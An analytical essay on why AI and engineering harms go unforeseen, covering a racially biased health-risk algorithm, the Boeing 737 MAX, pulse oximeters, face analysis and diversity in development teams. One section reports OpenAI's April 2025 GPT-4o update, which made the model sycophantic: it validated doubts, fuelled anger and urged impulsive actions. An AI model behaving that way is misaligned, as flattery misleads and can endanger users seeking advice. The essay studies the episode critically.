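American health systems run "care management" programmes that give very sick patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients who need them most. Industry estimates put the number of people these tools score at about 200 million a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools.

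The researchers had unusually good data from a large academic hospital, which gave them the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the inputs behind those scores, and the patients' later health and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

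The test for bias was whether Black and White patients with the same risk score were equally sick on average. Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of risk, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking to measure the effect on enrolment. They kept replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those the software selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

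The cause was what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. They wanted to know who would need care, but they used next year's medical costs as a stand-in. The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Poverty, distance, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may all contribute. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but that did not fix the problem.

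The information needed to find the bias already existed. Researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then retrained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, using the same inputs and methods. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

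An industry standard would probably not have revealed the problem. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The algorithm would have easily passed a performance standard based on that practice. Human review also made little difference. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

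The manufacturer's readiness to check the result and change the model suggests that the bias was an oversight. The developers could instead have accepted the harm, since health insurers care about cost. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, the one that predicted chronic conditions put almost twice as many Black patients in the top group as the one that predicted cost (26.7% against 14.1%), but its top group accounted for less of the total spending (12.1% against 16.5%). An insurer who wanted only to find expensive patients would prefer the model that predicted cost, despite its bias. The study can't show what the developers knew, because the researchers did not speak to the manufacturer until they had finished.

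*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also treats the case as a gap in knowledge. Data scientists may not have understood how unequal access to care would distort a cost measure, compliance teams may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment. The paper cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national check largely addresses that concern for this algorithm, but not for its competitors.

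### Accepted: the Boeing 737 MAX

The software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes used no machine learning, but the case belongs here because Congress obtained Boeing's internal records, which outsiders almost never see for an AI product.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them differently, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

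The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out what people at Boeing had noticed before the plane entered service:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds.
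- In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since presenting it as new might mean more certification work and more pilot training.
- In 2015 a Boeing employee whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to check designs on its behalf asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing still delivered the plane with MCAS dependent on one sensor.
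- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds and did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Hours after approving the redesign, it asked the FAA to let it take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and the officials who did so knew nothing of the redesign.
- In June 2016, after a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot might fight the system and end up badly out of trim. That is close to what happened in both crashes.

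Boeing had strong reasons to avoid delay because it was competing with a new Airbus model and had committed itself to building a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the FAA became concerned weeks after the first crash but took no action on the issue.

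The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, often in prosecutorial language, but much of the evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and presentations. A better reason for caution is that no one person may have known all the relevant facts. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react. If so, the company accepted a risk that the person signing for it did not understand. That affects the remedy, because punishing reckless managers won't help much if the warnings never reach them.

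The MAX had also passed one of the strictest approval systems in the world. Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the regulations were therefore defective. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the 10-second test. A more detailed standard for sensors would have helped, as would a simple rule requiring manufacturers to disclose test results that contradict their safety assumptions.

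### A chatbot that agreed too much

A weaker version of the same pattern appeared at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear even when it should have disagreed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company linked such behaviour to mental health risks and emotional dependence.

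OpenAI had several warnings. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, but nobody had added a sycophancy test to the pre-release checks. Some expert testers who tried the update by hand said the model felt slightly off, but the automated test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

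This is less damning than the Boeing record. The testers mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, so their warning was vague. OpenAI's account also describes a dangerous tendency without documenting an injury to any particular user. But this is the company's own account, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* relies largely on statements by OpenAI and its staff, including one by Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

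The episode best fits the unexamined class, though it also involved some acceptance of risk. OpenAI knew the failure mode by name but did not measure it, and then gave the numbers it had more weight than its own experts' unease. The formal safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but the people at risk here were ordinary users asking for advice, a use OpenAI said had become much more common over the previous year.

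### Are disasters usually surprises?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the Boeing pattern is typical. They say that people knew about the hazards before great industrial disasters, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They therefore reject the common view that these disasters are freak accidents. The paper describes six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn and finds signs of each failure in the AI industry.

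| Unlearned lesson | Earlier disaster | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Space shuttle *Challenger* | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot veto a release |
| Constant rush erodes safety margins | Chernobyl | Rapid releases in an "AI race" |
| Managers discourage bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
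| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility to operators | Uber's fatal self-driving crash | Blaming the person who was meant to check |

Silicon Valley Bank is their clearest example of an accepted risk. The bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds, and the bank responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors withdrew their money.

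The argument has a selection problem, because Kroll and colleagues start from disasters and look back for rushed work, bad incentives and ignored concerns. Most large organisations have some of these problems, and most never have a disaster like Chernobyl. Showing that these habits cause disasters would require comparing organisations that have them with similar ones that don't. The AI column of the table is also weaker than the historical one, because it mostly lists practices that look dangerous and few injuries that resulted from them. But even if some of the six lessons aren't causes, the evidence can still undermine the claim that AI harms come from a lack of foresight. It is enough that well-documented disasters often had well-documented warnings, as several of these plainly did.

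Kroll and colleagues' general claim that people knew about the hazards is also hard to reconcile with their lesson about safe parts. That lesson concerns failures that arise from *unforeseen* interactions, and for it they cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents really do come as a surprise.

### Perrow's objection

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that certain technologies will have accidents however careful everyone is. He attributed this to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with no time to stop and think. When a system has both properties, several small faults can combine into an accident that nobody has imagined. Extra safety devices may make matters worse,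 since each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

If Perrow is right, the optimistic argument's first premise would be true of some accidents. But experience would help less than it did with boilers, because the next accident would involve a new combination, and there are far too many combinations to test.

Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments. The full chain of events may have been unforeseeable, but its most dangerous step, cutting back the emergency cooling, was foreseeable. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in much the same way at another American plant, Davis-Besse, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had written a memo warning that this could damage the core, but the company had not passed the advice on to the operators at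 Three Mile Island.

The OpenAI update can be read in the same two ways. The company believes that several changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone, may have caused the problem in combination. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and together they weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. This resembles Perrow's description of an accident. But testing the finished model for sycophancy might have revealed the problem without anyone predicting the interaction or understanding the cause.

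Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic than Perrow. They found "high-reliability organisations" that ran complex systems for years with few serious accidents, because staff reported and investigated small irregularities. The two schools disagree about whether additional controls reduce risk or merely add complexity. Nancy Leveson, whose approach Kroll and colleagues follow, argues that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system, and that the best solution is to redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise.

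Leveson's method, STAMP, represents a system as a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller, which may be a person, a program or a regulator, gives commands to the level below and receives information back. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. They then look for commands that could produce those states, and for feedback that is missing or wrong. Analysts applying the method to the MAX would ask what happens if MCAS acts on a false reading, and how the pilots would know. They would not need to estimate the probability of a sensor failure. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the method works as well for AI, whose behaviour comes from examples and has no written specification.

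### The problem of hindsight

Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people judged that ending to have been more likely than the others did. An investigator who knows that a plane crashed will search 600,000 pages of documents and find the email in which someone predicted it. The same files may contain hundreds of emails in which people worried about parts that never failed.

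This objection is persuasive for vague warnings such as the unease of OpenAI's testers. Testers probably find something slightly off in many models that turn out well, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. The objection is less persuasive against the Boeing evidence. The 10-second test was a measurement, the pilot described its severity at the time, and the result contradicted an assumption the safety case depended on. Engineers didn't need to know the future to see that they needed a second sensor or a new analysis. The objection is also weak against the Obermeyer case, because comparing the health of patients with equal scores would have taken little effort and been worth doing whatever the result.

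In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) add that harms may be foreseeable to some people and not to others. They examined a sample of 35 papers from the first year that NeurIPS, a major conference, required AI researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. Some researchers counted only military uses or mass disasters as harm, some left ethics to whoever used the method later, and some exempted themselves because their work was theoretical. One team was confident that a failure of its method would confuse engineers but have no negative consequences for society.

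The sample was small, and Boyarskaya and colleagues did not check whether the papers led to any harm. Still, many of the gaps they found seem to involve harms that researchers could have foreseen but did not examine. For example, researchers built programs to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. The developers might not have guessed that use, but they could have expected people to apply the programs to text other than reviews.

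Boyarskaya and colleagues also cite a dilemma that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in the early 1980s. A new technology is easy to change, but the need for change becomes obvious only once change is slow and expensive. This seriously qualifies the idea that standards catch up, because experience improves foresight only after companies have built products, trained staff and signed contracts around the old design.

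### Do the same failures keep happening?

If ignorance were the main problem, each type of AI failure should become rarer once it is widely known. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that went online in 2020, exists partly to make that happen. Its founders modeled it on aviation's accident records.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) analyzes AI incident records. More than half of the incidents involved an unreliable model, 30.9% involved irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance, and 15.1% involved both kinds of failure. The paper concludes that developers could have prevented some of the incidents by applying published research, and it describes a gap between what researchers know and what developers do. An earlier classification, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), lists unanticipated interactions as one of many types of failure, along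 with faulty design, missing safety features, exaggerated claims and attempts at tasks that no system could do. It often traces failures to specific decisions by developers.

Both papers count or classify types of failure without following each type over time, so neither measures recurrence directly. The best evidence comes from court cases. In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Newspapers around the world covered the case. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts dealt with material that AI had made up.

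The same caution applies to these figures as to the steamboat deaths. Far more lawyers used chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, so the number of invented citations per brief may well have fallen even though the total rose. Incident databases also depend heavily on what journalists notice, which favours dramatic or funny failures over less visible ones, such as a biased score that no patient ever sees. The figures can show that known failure modes still cause harm, but not whether the industry is learning.

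No one has sorted a large sample of AI incidents by what the developers knew. A reasonable guess from the available evidence is that developers never checked for most of the documented harms, knew about and accepted a substantial minority, and could not have foreseen a few. The share they accepted could be much larger, because proving acceptance usually takes internal documents, which investigators rarely get. The first premise of the optimistic argument is therefore mostly wrong. Developers often failed to foresee the harm, but usually because they hadn't looked for it.

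### Remedies for each kind of harm

Ordinary product standards should work best against harms that no one has checked for, because once someone finds a failure mode, a standard can require every developer to test for it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* applies the Obermeyer finding in this way, with a question about whether the quantity a model predicts is a fair substitute for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers can easily answer yes, so a stronger standard would require them to repeat Obermeyer's comparison and report the result for each group of patients. New tests need to be added regularly. *Gender Shades*, an audit of face-analysis programs, found errors that did not show in the makers' overall accuracy figures, and OpenAI did not say it would add sycophancy to its release tests until after the failed update.

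For accepted harms, more tests help little unless someone can act on a bad result. Whoever decides on release should have all the evidence and should not lose money by waiting, so the decision usually belongs with a regulator or an independent reviewer. Makers should have to disclose test results that contradict their safety claims, and liability adds pressure. Kroll and colleagues recommend that companies give internal critics access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only a role.

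Companies can also bind themselves in advance. Large internet firms give each service an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate over a set period. If engineers use it up, the firm stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can override the rule but must explain why. This works because downtime costs the firm money. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI similarly promised to block launches over behaviour problems even if user tests looked good. When a company profits from a product that harms outsiders, such promises are likely to need a regulator to enforce them.

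Developers should handle deliberate misuse with the methods of computer security. They can hire people to attack a system before release, restrict its most dangerous functions, watch for abuse and update their defences. A standard should require them to keep doing this, since a fixed list of forbidden prompts would soon be obsolete.

For unforeseeable harms, the only realistic approach is to limit the damage and learn quickly. Developers can release a product to a small group first, monitor it closely and keep the previous version ready, and incident reports can warn other companies. OpenAI began to withdraw its update within four days of starting the release, whereas the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first crash. Fast withdrawal is much easier for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers than for an aircraft, but developers can't take back copies of a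 model that people have already downloaded.

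## Do diverse development teams anticipate more harms?

If developers miss most harms because they never look for them, one remedy is to hire people who would look in different places. Arguments for diversity in AI development often merge three claims:

- **Team diversity:** the people who build a system should have different backgrounds, because they will notice different hazards.
- **Test diversity:** developers should test a system on data and volunteers that represent everyone it will affect.
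- **Outside participation:** people who don't work for the developer but will live with the system should have a say in its design.

A development team doesn't need to be diverse to test its product on a representative sample, and diversity doesn't guarantee that it will. Diversity among test subjects is the easiest of the three to write into a product safety standard, because an inspector can count test subjects but can't easily check whether team members think differently from one another. The evidence for diverse testing is strong, while the evidence that diverse teams foresee more harms is thinner and mostly indirect.

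### Face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were a poor guide to how the programs treated different groups. In one, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs made these errors:

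| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the programs classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, and a company could have used those figures to argue that its product was ready for sale. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each program's errors. This gap persisted among the South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality, so worse photography in some parliaments doesn't explain it. All of the mistakes Microsoft's program made on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

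The audit is strong evidence for test diversity, but it provides no direct evidence about the teams. Kroll and colleagues cite it in support of diverse teams, though they admit they don't know who was on the teams that built the programs.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Seven months is too short to change much about who works at a large company, so better data and public embarrassment probably explain most of the improvement. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

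The best argument for team diversity in this case is the experience of one of the auditors, Joy Buolamwini. Buolamwini, who is Black, has described how face-tracking software at MIT failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. That experience led her to ask a question that the companies' published documentation did not address. But she worked for none of the companies, so her experience supports outside scrutiny at least as well as it supports diverse hiring.

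*Gender Shades* tested programs that sort faces by sex. Face recognition programs instead decide whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested hundreds of them, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results. Overall accuracy has improved greatly, but large gaps remain between groups. The top performer in March 2025 wrongly matched photographs of two different West African women over 65 about one time in 50, compared with one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best programs, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

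Those ratios may be too high, partly because mislabeled visa photographs can look like false matches and may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company put the practical difference between racial groups at a factor of about 1.5, though he has an interest in a low figure.

Face recognition programs developed in the West have done better on white faces, and those developed in East Asia have done better on East Asian faces, which might suggest that who builds a program matters. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the difference to the photographs each group of developers used for training. A more varied team might have collected more varied photographs, but an engineer of any background could fix the problem by getting better data. Better data is hard to get, though. One dataset had equal numbers of images from four racial groups,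 but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Many devices read too high on darker skin, so a patient's oxygen can be dangerously low while the display shows a safe level.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reports that at the University of Michigan, when the oximeter showed an oxygen level of 92 to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. It gives figures of 17% and 6% for a second group, from several hospitals.

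*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five devices from an English scheme for monitoring COVID patients at home. The devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin, but that was enough to substantially increase how many cases of low oxygen they missed.

The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to a medical commentary described in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. MedTech Dive reports that in 2013 the FDA recommended that makers test each pulse oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin.

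With so few dark-skinned volunteers, a device's overall accuracy can look acceptable even when its accuracy on dark skin is poor. Accuracy is usually measured by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a device is typically wrong by 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers and by 4 points on two dark-skinned ones. Its overall error is √((8 × 2² + 2 × 4²) / 10), or about 2.5 points. The FDA's limit was 3, so the device passes even though its errors are twice as large on dark skin.

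*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* tested 34 oximeters under controlled conditions and found that 22 met the FDA's limit and 28 met the international standard's looser 4-point limit. Many makers may not have followed even the 2013 advice. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries published since then for newly cleared oximeters mention testing on diverse skin tones. The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes a larger trial of at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups.

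The oximeter case supports test diversity and a requirement that devices pass separately for each group. It also gives some support to team diversity. Kroll and colleagues point out that Black engineers, who make up 5% of American engineers, did much of the work that led to an FDA alert in 2021. Earlier researchers had already measured the fault and judged it acceptable, but people whose own families it endangered may have been less willing to agree. If so, diversity in the profession affects which known risks engineers accept as well as which hazards they notice.

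### Crash-test dummies

The oldest of the usual examples comes from cars, and Gebru and colleagues compared male crash-test dummies to a biased dataset. The standard adult dummy for frontal crashes, the Hybrid III, dates from the 1970s and represents a man about 1.75 metres tall who weighs 78 kilograms. The female version represents a very small woman, about 1.5 metres tall and 49 kilograms, and is largely a scaled-down model of a man. The US government added this female dummy to the frontal test behind its star ratings for 2011 models and placed it in the passenger seat.

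Dipan Bose and colleagues studied American crashes from 1998 to 2008 and found that the odds of severe injury were 47% higher for women drivers wearing seat belts than for belted men in comparable crashes. The design of crash-test dummies does not explain the whole gap, although people often say it does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2021 that women tended to drive smaller cars and were more often in the car that was hit. When the Institute compared similar crashes, much of the difference disappeared, although women still had more serious leg injuries. The federal road safety agency has estimated that women were about 18% more likely than men to die in a comparable crash in cars built before the 2010 model year, but about 3% more likely in models from 2015 to 2020. The gap narrowed before any official test used a dummy modelled on an average woman.

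So crash-test dummies illustrate the value of diverse testing, though less dramatically than the usual account suggests. The deaths from early airbags are a clearer example. On team diversity, a Swedish engineer, Astrid Linder, led the development of a dummy modelled on an average woman for rear-end collisions, in which women suffer more whiplash than men. But this one example doesn't show that a man would have neglected the problem.

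### Why different blind spots help

The theoretical case for team diversity is stronger than these examples. Suppose five reviewers examine a product, and each has a 60% chance of missing a particular hazard. The chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, if their blind spots are independent, but 60% if their blind spots are identical.

Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases. If the reviewers share a blind spot completely for 30% of hazards and are independent for the rest, they miss a hazard 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 8% of the time, or about 23%. The shared blind spot accounts for 18 of those 23 percentage points, so adding a sixth reviewer of the same kind would only lower the total to about 21%.

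Independence can compensate for lower skill. Five independent reviewers who each miss 75% of hazards will together miss 24%, which is better than five identical reviewers who each miss 30%. But independent reviewers also raise more false alarms, which someone has to sort out. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a safe product 10% of the time, five independent reviewers will produce at least one mistaken objection 41% of the time.

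We can't tell from the arithmetic what makes people's blind spots differ. Sex or race might, but so might profession, age, disability, or past work in a hospital. Five engineers from five countries who took the same machine-learning course may share more assumptions about a medical product than an engineer and a nurse from the same street.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the stronger claim in 2004 that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals. They simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver had three fixed step lengths, between 1 and 12, and moved forward whenever a step would land on a higher number. Hong and Page formed one team from the ten solvers that did best alone and another from ten picked at random. When one member got stuck, the next continued from there. The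 random team averaged about 94.5 out of 100, and the team of top performers averaged about 92.6. The top performers had similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

1. No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
2. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. At every point short of the best solution, at least one type of solver can find an improvement.
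4. One type of solver is better on its own than all the others.

Suppose we draw a very large pool of solvers at random, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, a random team of a suitable size from this pool will do better than the same number of top performers. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck at the same solutions. A big random team includes every type, so by the third assumption somebody can always improve on the current solution until the team reaches the best one.

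The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the paper in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She found a gap in the proof that an extra condition fixes. More seriously, she argued that the theorem is trivial once stated plainly, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. She also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness, not diversity.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result, if measured properly. But he, Patrick Grim and others also found a limit to how far the result generalises. They replaced the random numbers with smoother landscapes, in which neighbouring solutions have similar values and a method that works well in one place works well in another. Teams of top performers could then win.

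Thompson is right that the theorem gives little support to an argument about hiring. Applied to safety, its third assumption means that at least one person in the pool would notice any given hazard, which is false for unforeseeable harms. The theorem also assumes that the solvers agree on which solution scores higher, whereas people disagree about what counts as a harm. Finally, the theorem concerns differences in method, and we need experiments to find out whether demographic differences produce them.

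### An experiment with engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran the most direct experiment available. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them in a university training course and the rest freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information on a job application. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew. To detect bias, the researchers also submitted pairs of applicants identical except for sex.

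The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One received training data that represented the population badly, as real data often do.
- A second received representative data.
- A third received the bad data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth received the bad data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting it.

Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Better data helped directly, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing scatter, but had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most engineers didn't follow it.

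Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. This counts against the simplest argument for diverse teams, that a woman on the team will catch bias against women. The experiment isn't conclusive for every group, since only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino.

However, two male engineers were more likely to make similar mistakes than a man and a woman were, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions gave better results than averaging two men's. If two engineers' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of *r*, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it if they are perfectly correlated.

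On this evidence, a mixed team may do better than you would expect from any one of its members, even if no member is especially alert to bias. But predicting test scores is a narrow task with a right answer, while asking what a talking toy might say to a toddler is more open-ended. Different experiences could matter more in the open-ended task, though Cowgill and colleagues didn't test that.

### Raters and red teams

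Studies of safety raters come closer to that kind of task. AI companies pay people to flag a model's unsafe answers and to red-team the model, which means deliberately attacking it to find failures. Christopher Homan and colleagues (2023) had 252 raters of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups judge 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots. Judgements varied with combinations of these characteristics. Ethnicity and sex interacted most strongly among South Asian and East Asian women, and South Asian and Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to how severe the harm was. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in how people judged 1,000 prompts and the images AI programs made from them.

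In a red-teaming study, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) asked people to attack a language model with prompts about particular demographic groups. Members of the targeted group and outsiders then judged the results, and members were more likely to find that the model had broken the rules.

Flagging more conversations doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because these studies have no independent measure of which conversations were harmful. But a developer that uses a narrow panel may not learn that many of its customers would object. It should at least report the results for each group, since a majority vote would hide the disagreement, just as the average did for oximeters.

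Demographic categories are also a crude way to find people who disagree. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to flag anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to flag harmless posts in African American English. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found that giving a model raters' age, sex, education and sexuality did little to improve its predictions of their individual judgements. A company that wants different judgements would therefore do better to check whether its raters disagree than to rely on demographic quotas.

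### AI tools that list harms

A developer can also ask an AI model what might go wrong, which is much cheaper than recruiting a panel. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built AHA!, a tool that prompts for examples of harm by combining a proposed use of AI with common kinds of failure and the people it might affect. They collected 4,113 examples for five proposed uses, some from a language model and some from paid members of the public. The combined list was more varied than the list from either source alone. Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 42 people who were designing AI applications and found that users of a similar tool, Farsight, became better at identifying harms without it.

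Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and current ones would probably write better lists. But asking five models instead of one may add less than it appears to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is the same problem as with the five identical reviewers, and it is a reason to use the tools alongside people.

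Teams also have to sort a long list of possible harms. Neither study followed real products to see whether the tools predicted the harms that later occurred, the evidence a standard-setter would most want.

### Bringing in outsiders

Whatever their background, employees work for the developer, and few will ever be subject to a welfare algorithm or a police search. Official guidance therefore recommends involving the people who will be. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 22 of which expected participation to help developers anticipate risks. They then surveyed 130 people who worked on commercial AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

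Companies mostly consulted people who might buy or use the product. In the survey, 58% of respondents had involved typical users. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected the public. 11% had involved non-users affected by their system, although 32% said their system affected such people. Respondents who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

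Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which happen after a company has decided what to build. None of the ten interviewees had worked with the people a system would affect to decide its purpose. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

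The sample was small and came largely from an online recruitment platform, so the percentages are rough. Kallina and colleagues also measured who took part but did not measure whether participation prevented harm. Still, a survey of people willing to spend 20 minutes on the subject seems more likely to overstate participation than to understate it.

Participation can work when outsiders have real power. Kroll and colleagues describe ORES, a system that Wikipedia used to assess edits. Volunteer editors could report problems, audit test versions, adjust the settings and relabel the training data, and they corrected many errors and biases. Wikipedia is an unusually favourable setting because the people affected already ran the site. Rejected loan applicants have no such role at a bank. If a standard only required the bank to consult them, the bank could easily comply by holding a focus group.

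### When someone notices and nothing changes

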